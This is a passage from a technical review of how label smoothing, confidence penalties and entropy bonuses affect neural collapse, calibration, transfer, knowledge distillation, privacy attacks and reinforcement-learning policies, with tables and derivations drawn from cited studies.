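- The class means become equally distant from their common center and from each other. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, every pair of means is 96.4° apart as seen from the center.
- Each template lines up with the mean of its class.
- Choosing the highest logit becomes the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

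In a fully collapsed network, every training image of a cat has the same logits and therefore the same confidence, no matter how blurred or unusual the image is.

Guo, Ross and colleagues trained networks on three small image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, for 800 passes through the data, with and without smoothing at α = 0.05. The smoothed networks collapsed sooner and ended with less variation within each class, relative to the distance between classes, and more evenly spaced class means. The alignment between templates and means was about the same with and without smoothing. Changing α between 0.02 and 0.8 made little difference, but values very close to 0 or 1 produced less collapse.

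The paper's theory accounts for the speed better than for the final degree of collapse. It uses a simplified model in which training can place each image's feature vector anywhere, as if the earlier layers were infinitely flexible. It also assumes classes of equal size, at least as many feature dimensions as classes, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, applied to both templates and features. Under these assumptions the best solution is complete collapse with or without smoothing. Only the scale differs. The solution implies that the correct logit exceeds the others by

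ln(K/(s + α) − K + 1)

where s depends on the strength of the weight decay and the number of training images. With ten classes and s = 0.01, the gap is 6.9 without smoothing and 5.1 at α = 0.05. Since s and α simply add up, weight decay has the same effect on the ideal output as extra smoothing.

In a second theorem, Guo, Ross and colleagues prove that smoothing makes the slopes of the loss near this solution more even, if either the templates or the features are held fixed. This would let training converge faster, because training is slow when the loss is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. The stronger collapse at the end of training is an experimental finding.

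### Features that suit only the training classes

Collapsed features work well for the original task but poorly for others. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine loss functions, eight times each. They froze the networks and trained simple linear classifiers on the feature vectors to recognize other things, such as foods or car models. Class separation in the table is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance within a class to the average distance overall, so complete collapse would score 1. The distances depend only on the angles between feature vectors.

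| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Penalty on logit size | 77.7% | 0.601 | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

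Of the losses compared, plain cross-entropy had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but produced the best features for most other tasks. Losses that separated the classes more tended to have lower average transfer accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Label smoothing had one of the milder effects, though it still cut the main measure of within-class variation used in research on neural collapse from 21.2 to 9.0.

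The nine losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied one setting, the temperature, within a single loss. That loss, cosine softmax, computes each logit from the angle between the feature vector and a class template, then divides it by the temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but it increased class separation from 0.562 to 0.770 and reduced accuracy on cars from 45.1% to 25.7%.

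The pet collection is an exception. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, and losses with somewhat greater separation did slightly better on this collection than plain cross-entropy. Features with high separation also did best when Kornblith and colleagues retrained the last layer on ImageNet's own classes using only 40,000 images. They conclude that such features are overfitted to the set of classes rather than to the training images.

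Zhou and colleagues made similar measurements for MaxSup, their alternative to smoothing that penalizes the highest logit. The distances again depend only on angles.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Plain | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance within a class, training images | 0.311 | 0.263 | 0.293 |
| Distance within a class, validation images | 0.331 | 0.254 | 0.300 |
| Distance overall, validation images | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.596 |
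| Linear classifier on CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 74.6% | 81.0% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that smoothing compresses each class and that MaxSup largely avoids this. The third row complicates that claim. Smoothing brought the validation images closer together both within and between classes. The distance within a class was 56% of the overall distance for the plain network, 54% with smoothing and 50% with MaxSup. Relative to the overall distance, smoothing compressed the classes only slightly on new images, and MaxSup compressed them more.

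The loss in transfer accuracy is also smaller than it first appears. A linear classifier has its own penalty on large weights, whose strength the researcher has to choose. When Zhou and colleagues searched a wider range of strengths, the three CIFAR-10 scores became 91.7%, 90.1% and 91.0%, so the gap shrank from 6.8 points to 1.6. The smoothed features contained most of the information that the first classifier missed, but that classifier was too badly tuned to use it. Larger gaps remained on finer distinctions even after the wider search. Smoothing lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on CIFAR-100, 5.7 on bird species and 6.1 on flowers, and MaxSup recovered between half and two-thirds of that loss.

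### How collapsed features can give calibrated confidence

Smoothing often lowers ECE, even though a network that gave every image in a class the same confidence would seem a poor source of probabilities. Müller and colleagues noticed this tension, and their plots partly explain it. In the smoothed CIFAR-100 network, training images formed tight clusters, but validation images spread from the corners of the triangle towards its center, where confidence is lower. The collapse was strongest on images the network had memorized, while calibration depends on the confidence it gives new images.

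The ImageNet measurements do not show the same spreading. With smoothing, the distance within a class was slightly smaller on validation images (0.254) than on training images (0.263), while in the plain network it was larger on validation images. This may be because networks memorize ImageNet less completely. Another possible reason is that distances based on angles ignore the length of a feature vector, and a shorter vector gives smaller logits and lower confidence. The explanation from the plots is therefore well supported only for the smaller datasets.

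A low ECE also doesn't prove that a network has kept the details of individual images, as forecaster A shows. Before recalibration by temperature scaling, Kornblith and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet network was better than the plain one on both ECE (0.016 against 0.073) and cross-entropy (0.947 against 0.981). After scaling, it was worse on both ECE (0.044 against 0.027) and cross-entropy (0.941 against 0.917), even though the plain network made more mistakes. As in translation, the distortion built into smoothed targets could explain such a small gap in cross-entropy.

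Guo, Ross and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Smoothing lowered ECE before temperature scaling, but after scaling the smoothed networks had higher ECE, at 1.89% against 1.41% on CIFAR-10 and 6.52% against 5.56% on CIFAR-100. On STL-10, the smoothed networks had higher ECE both before scaling (12.51% against 10.51%) and after it (2.12% against 1.30%). The researchers attribute the worse calibration to collapse that extends to new images. In a long training run on CIFAR-10, the features of misclassified test images kept moving closer to the mean of the wrong class. The network's confidence in these mistakes increased, and ECE began to rise. The timing fits their explanation, though other things were changing in the network as well.

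### Erased, unreported or never learned

If a model's confidence does not reflect some fact about an image, the network may never have learned that fact, or it may have learned it in its earlier layers and erased it before the feature vector. It is also possible that the feature vector still contains the fact but the reported confidence does not reflect it. The model has knowledge that it fails to report only in this last case.

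Two findings suggest that smoothed networks do learn the missing details. First, the mutual information between images and logits rose before it fell. Second, Kornblith and colleagues compared networks layer by layer, measuring whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. Networks trained with different losses were much alike except in roughly the last third of their layers. When the researchers retrained all the layers on each new task instead of freezing them, smoothing was no longer a disadvantage, with average accuracies of 86.3% for smoothing and 86.2% for plain cross-entropy. That result is ambiguous by itself, because retraining could have taught the network the details afresh. Together with the layer comparison, it suggests that smoothing discards information in the later layers.

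Linear classifiers trained on frozen features help show whether smoothing erased information or only kept it out of the model's output. If a well-tuned classifier does as well on smoothed features as on plain ones, the information is still there. CIFAR-10 comes close to this, with only a small gap remaining. Logit normalization improves the ranking of answers without retraining, which shows that some of the information missing from the output survives even in the logits. The gaps on birds and flowers are better evidence of erasure, but they show only that a linear classifier can't find the information. When Kornblith and colleagues also classified images by their nearest neighbors among the feature vectors, smoothing did slightly better than plain training on one collection of birds and worse on food and cars.

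These transfer tests have a more basic limit because they measure only what information the features contain about other sets of classes. A network's features could lose the information about which poodles look like fish and still contain information about which poodles the network is likely to misclassify. A direct test would train a small predictor on each layer, in plain and smoothed networks, to judge whether the network's answer is right. If the predictor trained on the feature vector beat the network's reported confidence, the features would contain information about errors that the reported confidence leaves out. If the predictor succeeded only on earlier layers, later layers would have erased that information. If it failed on every layer of the smoothed network but succeeded on the plain one, the smoothed network would probably never have learned the information. Neither Kornblith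 and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues ran this test.

### Why language models are different

A language model also has a template for each possible answer, but it has far more answers than feature dimensions. Placing C templates equally far apart, as the corners of a regular simplex, requires at least C − 1 dimensions. The translation model that Müller and colleagues studied had about 30,000 tokens (words and word fragments) but only 512 dimensions, so its templates could not all be equally far apart. With label smoothing, its projections still tended to form tight clusters. The model predicted only about 80% of next tokens correctly on its training data, so even the training-data plots contained many errors.

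Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which neural collapse normally appears. Language modeling meets none of them because there are too many classes, some tokens are far more common than others, training usually stops after a few passes through the data, and identical contexts can have different continuations. In the children's stories they used, a comma follows "Once upon a time" only three-quarters of the time. They trained models with between 64 and 1,024 feature dimensions on a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens, which is too many for the class means to form a simplex. Larger models and longer training reduced the variation within each token's class and spread the class means more evenly, but the templates did not come to line up with the means.

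In models of ordinary size, feature vectors still vary widely between contexts that lead to the same next token. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured this variation in 14 public language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It made up 79% to 91% of all variation in the feature vectors, apart from one outlier at 69%, and showed no consistent trend with model size.

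Abrahao also proves that some of this variation is unavoidable. Take a category of two tokens, such as "he" and "she", and let q be the average probability of the first when the model chooses between them. Let I be the mutual information between the context and that choice, and let R be the largest allowed distance between the two templates. Then the spread of the feature vectors D, defined as their average squared distance from their mean, satisfies

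D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

If the context never affects the choice, I is zero and the features may collapse to a point. If q is 0.5, I is 0.3 and R is 2, D must be at least 0.3. The proof covers only pairs of tokens, and Abrahao leaves the general case as a conjecture. The bound is also loose, since in 286 pairs from four models, the variation along the direction that separates the two tokens was typically 21 times the minimum.

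The proof applies to any model that computes its probabilities from templates in this way, including a smoothed one. Smoothing therefore can't completely collapse the features of a language model that still uses context to choose between words. It could bring the variation closer to the minimum, or lower the minimum by pushing the templates further apart. Neither Abrahao nor Wu and Papyan compared models trained with and without smoothing, so the size of any effect is unknown. Wu and Papyan also left out instruction tuning. A model trained for several passes over a small set of instructions may memorize them, which would make it more like the image classifiers in which collapse is strongest.

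## What a second model can learn from a smoothed one

Most people who use a model see only its outputs, not its feature vectors. Training another model on those outputs is one way to measure how much information they contain. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the name and used the method to compress large models into ones that need less computation to deploy. If a student learns more from the teacher's probabilities than from the correct labels, the probabilities must contain information that the labels lack.

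### Why wrong answers carry information

Suppose a network reads two handwritten 2s. It gives the first a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and gives the second the same two figures the other way round. Both images have the same label, but the small probabilities show that one looks slightly like a 3 and the other slightly like a 7. Figures this small have almost no effect on the cross-entropy that the student minimizes. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the temperature of both models during distillation and set the student's back to 1 afterwards. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only possible answers, the targets for the first image would be:

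| Temperature | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 53.9% | 27.0% | 19.1% |

At very high temperatures, distillation amounts to minimizing the squared differences between the two models' logits. The student's trainer can do this without access to the teacher's logits. Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) explain in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* that raising each of the teacher's output probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1 has the same effect as using a temperature of T.

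Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test once they had raised its logit for 3 by a constant to make up for the missing examples. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

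A teacher passes on more than the similarity between classes. Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, add that the teacher's confidence in the correct label varies from example to example, so the student also learns how hard each one is. Softer targets also limit overfitting, as label smoothing does, even if they contain no information about the image. Müller and colleagues therefore argue that distillation is worthwhile only if the student beats one trained with label smoothing and no teacher. Ye and colleagues use the same comparison to formally define a model as distillable for a given student if at least one distillation method makes that student more accurate than label smoothing does.

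### A better teacher with a worse student

Müller and colleagues noticed a problem with smoothed teachers when they tried to reproduce the MNIST result.

| Teacher's training | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels and dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| Label smoothing, no dropout | 0.59% | 0.91% |

The smoothed teacher was more accurate than the other teacher, but its student was less accurate. The smoothed teacher was also trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Hinton and colleagues say dropout works like averaging many networks, and such averages make good teachers. Some of the gap between the students may therefore come from the lack of dropout.

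A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, varied only the smoothing. Raising α as high as 0.6 made a 56-layer teacher more accurate, but its students, which had an older and simpler design, did no better than students trained directly with label smoothing, and sometimes did worse. Students of the unsmoothed teacher beat the directly trained students at every temperature. Müller and colleagues attribute the difference to the tight clusters in the smoothed teacher's features, which make its probabilities nearly the same for every picture in a class.

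Ye and colleagues later produced this effect on purpose, to stop competitors from copying a model through its outputs. Their training loss penalizes the average divergence between each image's output and the average output for its class. They apply the penalty at whichever temperatures make those differences largest, so that a copier can't recover them by softening the outputs. The resulting networks were more accurate than ordinary ones, but none of the distillation methods tested produced a student that beat one trained with label smoothing. So a model can give better answers while a student learns less from its probabilities.

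### The reply: smoothing separates similar classes

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, accept that smoothing erases some information but argue that a student doesn't need most of it. A student can easily distinguish a poodle from a tench, so information about how much each poodle resembles a tench is of little use. Distinguishing a toy poodle from a miniature poodle is harder, and smoothing moved the clusters for those two breeds further apart.

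The student models did better with smoothed teachers. On ImageNet, where the smoothed and unsmoothed teachers were almost equally accurate, switching to the smoothed one raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student from 71.4% to 71.8% and of a ResNet-50 student from 76.3% to 77.1%. The gains were larger on photographs of bird species, but there the smoothed teacher was 1.6 points more accurate than the unsmoothed one, which could explain the larger gains.

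Shen and colleagues also tried to measure the erased information by calculating how much a teacher's probabilities vary among images of the same class. Smoothing lowered this variance by only about 3% for ResNet-50. But the measure squares differences in probability, so it mainly reflects changes in the largest probabilities. A shift from one in a billion to one in a million barely affects it, though a high temperature would make that shift visible to a student.

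### The answer depends on the temperature

Shen and colleagues distilled at a temperature of 1. In the MNIST experiment, Müller and colleagues had trained the student to match logits, which is equivalent to a high temperature. In *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022), Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues varied the temperature to see whether it explained the disagreement. The table gives the accuracy of their ImageNet students. Both teachers were ResNet-50 networks with about 76% accuracy, and the smoothed one used α = 0.1.

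| Temperature | ResNet-18, unsmoothed teacher | ResNet-18, smoothed teacher | ResNet-50, unsmoothed teacher | ResNet-50, smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 71.6% | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 68.4% | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 69.6% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 75.8% |

For the smaller student, the smoothed teacher was as good as the unsmoothed one at a temperature of 1 and about three points worse at 2 and 3. Chandrasegaran and colleagues explain this by "systematic diffusion". Even after smoothing, their teacher gave pictures of standard poodles a higher probability of being miniature or toy poodles than of being anything unrelated. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities of these similar breeds closer to that of the correct one. The student then learns features for standard poodles that lie nearer to those for miniature poodles, which undoes the separation that made the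 smoothed teacher useful. Supporting this, they found that a higher temperature moved each of ten dog and snake classes relatively closer to similar classes and further from unrelated ones on the training images.

Diffusion can't be the whole explanation. The ResNet-50 student's features also diffused, yet at a temperature of 3 the student still did slightly better with the smoothed teacher. The researchers also saw diffusion with some unsmoothed teachers, where they think it can help.

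The student's size may matter because a smoothed teacher gives some probability to many unrelated classes. Chandrasegaran and colleagues point out that each unrelated class still has a negligible probability after the temperature is raised, but their total is not negligible. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, an ideal smoothed teacher that is certain of its answer gives it 90% and every other class 0.01%. At a temperature of 2, the correct class falls to 8.7% and the other 999 share the remaining 91.3%. Much of the student's training then goes into matching hundreds of nearly identical probabilities. A large student can match them and still learn the rest, but a small one may lose accuracy. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it fits a result from Hinton and colleagues, whose larger MNIST students did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while a very small one did best between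 2.5 and 4.

Temperature doesn't fully settle the dispute either. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Müller and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for the smoothed teachers, and the students still did no better than with label smoothing alone. The teacher classified nearly all its training images correctly, so its outputs may have collapsed more completely than an ImageNet teacher's. In English-to-German translation, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowered students' scores by about three BLEU points with either teacher, and the smoothed teacher's students scored slightly higher throughout.

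Softening an ordinary teacher can also help. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 teachers on CIFAR-100. The teacher's calibration error accounted for about 90% of the variation in student accuracy, while its accuracy accounted for 56% to 68%. Dividing the teacher's logits by a further 1.5 improved nearly all students, and on ImageNet it raised one student's accuracy from 68.6% to 71.6%. Better calibration may not be the reason, because in one case the division made the teacher underconfident and increased its calibration error from 0.081 to 0.131, but the student still gained a point. The division neither adds nor removes information, so a student's accuracy evidently depends on the scale of the teacher's probabilities as well as on the information in them.

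### What the outputs reveal about training data

Models other than students can also extract information from a classifier. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face recognition system tries to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) found that label smoothing makes such attacks more successful, especially when the system has few training photographs of each person.

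Struppek and colleagues use a small two-dimensional example to illustrate why smoothing helps an attacker. An ordinary network is highly confident almost everywhere, even far from any training example, so high confidence is a poor guide to where the examples lie. A smoothed network is highly confident only near them, so an attacker who searches for high confidence ends up close to the real data. Negative smoothing, which pushes confidence up instead of down, made attacks much less successful and reduced accuracy modestly. The researchers kept this training stable by starting without smoothing and introducing negative smoothing gradually.

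The privacy and distillation results are compatible because they concern different information. Smoothing hides the differences between pictures of the same person, which a student model learns from, but it also exposes what those pictures have in common, which helps an attacker. Lower confidence can therefore make a model's outputs less informative for distillation and more informative for an attack on privacy.

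### Language models: probabilities or only text

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes between training a student model to match the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary and training it on whole sequences that the teacher has written. A student that receives only text sees one token drawn from those probabilities at each step. A token with a probability of one in a thousand turns up about once in a thousand draws from the same context, and long contexts rarely repeat. Changing the temperature afterwards cannot recover probabilities that the student never received.

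Flattened probabilities also harm a student trained only on the teacher's text more directly, because they put random words into that text. Sampling at a lower temperature removes most of these words, but also plausible alternatives. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (Cha and Cho, 2025) studied that trade-off with a chain of three models. The largest stood in for the true source of text, a second, smaller model learned from it, and a third learned from the second. As the second model became more selective, the third wrote text to which the largest model assigned higher probability, but it covered less of the variety in the largest model's own text.

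Students that learn from a teacher's probabilities rarely get all of them, because storing one for every token takes a lot of space. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) tests a shortcut that keeps the teacher's 50 highest probabilities and divides the remaining probability equally among all tokens, much as label smoothing does. The table compares students trained this way with students that learned from ordinary text or from the teacher's full probabilities.

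| Training targets | Cross-entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no teacher | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 50, remainder spread equally | 2.85 | 0.4% |
| Full probabilities | 2.74 | 0.7% |

The student with the equal shares had the lowest calibration error but the worst predictions, worse than those of the student with no teacher. Real tokens differ enormously in frequency, so equal shares replace useful information with false information. On benchmark tasks, however, this student scored 41.2, slightly above the student with no teacher (40.4) but below the student with full probabilities (42.1).

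Higher entropy in a student model can accompany either better or worse predictions. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that most students that improved through distillation became less confident but predicted text better, because they put less probability on their confident mistakes. When a weak teacher had a large influence, the student also became less confident, but its predictions got worse.

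The teacher's entropy is equally ambiguous. In *Distilling What Matters*, Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) warn that uncertain teachers can harm a well-calibrated student, and their method suppresses updates when the teacher is more uncertain than the student. That makes sense if the teacher's entropy reflects ignorance, but a confidence penalty raises entropy even on questions the teacher can answer. The same filter might therefore suppress useful updates from a penalized teacher. None of these experiments compares language models that differ only in whether their training penalized confidence. The closest evidence is the translation experiment, where smoothing made little difference.

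### Knowledge that never reaches the student

A student can fail even when its teacher knows the subject well. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, used a language model with 7 billion parameters to teach one with 86 million. The teacher answered 71.4% of MMLU questions correctly. A student trained with the teacher's output probabilities scored 24.5%, about the same as guessing. A student trained on smoothed labels without a teacher scored 33.8%. This attempt at distillation failed the test that defines a distillable model, but that doesn't mean the teacher knew less than smoothed labels could teach.

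The same experiments suggest that outputs can leave out knowledge that exists inside a model. Brown and Russell trained a probe, a small network that predicts the correct answer from the teacher's hidden states. On algebra problems with five options, the probe was right 50.3% of the time and the teacher's own output 44.7%. The probe's average confidence was 52%, close to its accuracy, while the teacher's was 74.5%. Students inherited some of this difference:

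| Source of the student's targets | Student's accuracy | Student's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's output | 26.6% | 48% |
| Probe on hidden states | 29.4% | 35.5% |

However, the probe had an advantage because it was trained on correct answers. Tuning the teacher itself on those answers raised its accuracy to 52.3%, so part of the probe's lead may come from learning the task rather than from extracting knowledge that doesn't show up in the teacher's answers. A student trained only on the correct answers reached 29.3%, almost the same as the probe's student.

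Success in distillation is stronger evidence than failure. If a student trained on the teacher's outputs beats one trained with label smoothing, those outputs must contain something useful beyond the labels. If it doesn't, the outputs may lack that information, but the student may also be too small or the temperature wrong. Even if the outputs do lack it, the teacher's hidden states may still hold it. Like the transfer tests, student accuracy is weak evidence of whether the teacher can distinguish its likely errors from its correct answers.

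Probes could help show whether a smoothed teacher's hidden states still contain information missing from its outputs. Researchers could train students on the outputs of smoothed and unsmoothed teachers, then on the outputs of probes of the teachers' hidden states, and see whether the smoothed teacher's disadvantage disappears.

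## What an entropy bonus does in reinforcement learning

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty both modify a loss that compares the model's probabilities with a correct label. Reinforcement learning has no such label. Instead, the model acts, and a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward. The model draws its actions from a probability distribution called its policy. For a language model, each action is a token, and the reward often arrives only when the response is complete. If a program can check the result, as with the final answer to a math problem, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to train models to reason.

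An entropy bonus adds β · H(π) to the reward, where H(π) is the entropy of the policy π. The supervised confidence penalty adds the same term to a proper scoring rule. The reward here is not a proper scoring rule, so the resulting probabilities have a different meaning.

### A bonus for exploring

A policy learns only from the actions it tries, so it may settle on the first approach that earns some reward and never discover a better one. Pereyra and colleagues trace the entropy bonus to work by Williams and Peng in 1991, which used it to keep a policy from settling too early. They also point out that exploration in reinforcement learning matters most at the start of training, whereas a confidence penalty in supervised learning should be weak at the start and strong near the end, when overfitting sets in.

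Exploration doesn't require accurate probabilities. If a policy tries an unpromising option 10% of the time to learn more about it, that 10% is not an estimate of the chance that the option is good.

Reinforcement learning itself pushes entropy down strongly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, describes a feedback loop. Training raises the probability of whatever worked, which lowers entropy. The model then explores less, finds fewer new successes and reinforces an even narrower set of behaviors. Without intervention, the model ends up very confident and stops learning.

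### The best policy, with and without a bonus

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and among all the questions that look the same to the model, the first answer is right 80% of the time and the second 20%. A policy that chose the answers in those proportions would earn an average reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while one that always chose the first would earn 0.80. Without an entropy bonus, the best policy is always to choose the first answer, and this would be true even if the chances were 51% and 49%, so the policy's probabilities don't show how likely that answer is to be right.

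The average reward here is 1 minus the expected absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a score that rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a correctness reward as unaffected by how confidently or consistently a model answers. That is true of a single response, but averaged over many responses the reward favors certainty.

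With a bonus, training maximizes

Σₐ πₐ rₐ + β · H(π)

where rₐ is the expected reward of answer a and πₐ is the probability of choosing it. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so the slope rₐ − β(ln πₐ + 1) must be the same for every answer. Solving for πₐ gives

πₐ = exp(rₐ/β) / Σ_b exp(r_b/β)

This is a softmax with expected rewards as the logits and β as the temperature. With two answers, the odds of choosing the first are exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). For chances of 80% and 20%, the difference in reward is 0.6, and β = 0.433 makes the odds exactly 4 to 1, so the policy chooses the first answer 80% of the time. The same β does not work for other questions:

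| Chance that the first answer is right | Policy at β = 0.1 | Policy at β = 0.433 | Policy at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 88% | 61% | 55% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 80% | 65% |
| 95% | 99.99% | 89% | 71% |
| 100% | 99.995% | 91% | 73% |

For the policy's probabilities to match the true chance, β would have to be 0.49 when that chance is 60%, 0.433 at 80% and 0.31 at 95%, so no single value makes them truthful. Reducing β doesn't help either, because it moves the ideal policy back toward certainty. This differs from a supervised confidence penalty, where a weaker penalty brings the ideal report closer to the truth.

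The bonus does preserve information about doubt. In each column the policy's probability rises with the true chance, and anyone who knows β can recover that chance from the policy's probability p:

q = 1/2 + (β/2) · ln(p/(1 − p))

As with the confidence penalty, the top probability alone is a less reliable guide to whether the top answer is right when there are more than two answers. At β = 0.433, the policy chooses its top answer 53% of the time if the answers' true chances of being right are 60%, 40% and 0%. It does so 56% of the time if they are 60%, 20% and 20%, although the top answer is equally likely to be right in both cases.

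In practice, the strength of the bonus relative to the reward also varies between questions. Many recent experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which draws several responses to each question, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If four of eight responses are right, a right response scores 2 points more than a wrong one. If seven of eight are right, the difference is about 3 points. The same bonus is therefore weaker relative to the reward on the second question, so no single formula would undo its effect on both.

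### Staying close to a reference model

Developers often penalize a policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the KL divergence from the reference to the policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows how this relates to an entropy bonus:

−D(π‖π₀) = H(π) + Σₐ πₐ ln π₀(a)

Here π₀ is the reference model. The first term is the entropy bonus and the second rewards actions that the reference model considers likely. If the reference is uniform, the second term is constant and only the bonus matters. In general, the best policy is proportional to

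π₀(a) · exp(rₐ/β)

This policy gives some probability to every action that is possible under the reference model, so in theory it can never put all its probability on one answer. But the alternatives can still be very unlikely.

A reference penalty doesn't keep a calibrated model calibrated. Suppose the reference model gives the two answers their true chances of being right, 80% and 20%. Its odds are 4 to 1, and at β = 0.433 the reward multiplies them by 4, so the new policy chooses the first answer with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. With a stronger penalty, β = 1, it does so 88% of the time. The reference model's probabilities already reflected how often each answer is right, and training on the reward factors that in twice. Only an infinitely strong penalty, which would prevent any learning, would keep the policy at 80%.

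*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to maximizing expected reward. A reference penalty only opposes the pressure towards a single outcome, and it needs careful tuning. The paper instead divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, so that the ideal policy chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the two-answer example, that policy would choose the first answer 80% of the time, and its probabilities would also match the chances in the 60% and 95% cases. This is because the division cancels the policy's own probabilities from the average update, which then equals the update from cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule. The paper proposes the method to fix collapse, but by this arithmetic it would also remove the incentive for the policy's probabilities to differ from its actual chances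 of being right.

### Many wordings, one answer

The two-answer example treats each answer as a single action. But a language model can express the same answer in many ways, so an entropy bonus on its tokens rewards variety in wording as much as variety in answers.

Suppose one model, when asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" in four different phrasings, each a quarter of the time. The entropy over its responses is ln 4, or about 1.39. A second model answers "Canberra" half the time and "Sydney" the other half, so its entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. The first model would receive the larger bonus, even though only the second is uncertain about the capital.

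Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to separate the two kinds of variety, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024 to detect made-up answers. An evaluator draws several responses to a question, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy over the groups. The first model's semantic entropy is zero, and the second's is still 0.69.

Differences in the number of wordings per answer also distort the optimum. In the earlier example, β = 0.433 made the first answer, which is right 80% of the time, four times as likely as the second, which is right 20% of the time. If the first answer has one wording and the second has four, each of the four earns the same expected reward and is a quarter as likely as the first answer. The policy then gives each answer half the time. A bonus on semantic entropy would avoid this, but training would then have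 to group responses by meaning.

A large vocabulary makes an entropy bonus on tokens hard to control. Suppose a model makes a single choice among 150,000 tokens, of which one earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing. With a bonus weight of β = 0.05, the ideal policy picks the right token 99.97% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so only 13% of the time, because the small probabilities of the wrong tokens add up to 87%.

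### Calibration before and after post-training

Post-training is the tuning that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. The best-known evidence that it harms calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave to options A to D with its accuracy on part of the MMLU exam. It found the model "highly calibrated" before post-training and significantly less so afterwards. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so a general loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the change.

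GPT-4's post-training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects what people prefer. OpenAI withheld further details of the method, so the comparison can't show how an entropy bonus or a reference penalty affected the result. The comparison also measures only calibration, so the tuned model's confidence may still have separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

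Nakkiran and colleagues made a more informative comparison using three related versions of Mistral-7B. The original model and a version tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a third version, which had also gone through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and was significantly miscalibrated. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and its loss comes from the formula for the best policy under a reference penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the first two versions were trained with proper losses and the third was not. The result also fits the arithmetic above, in which a reference penalty limits how far a policy moves but doesn't keep its probabilities accurate.

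### Entropy collapse

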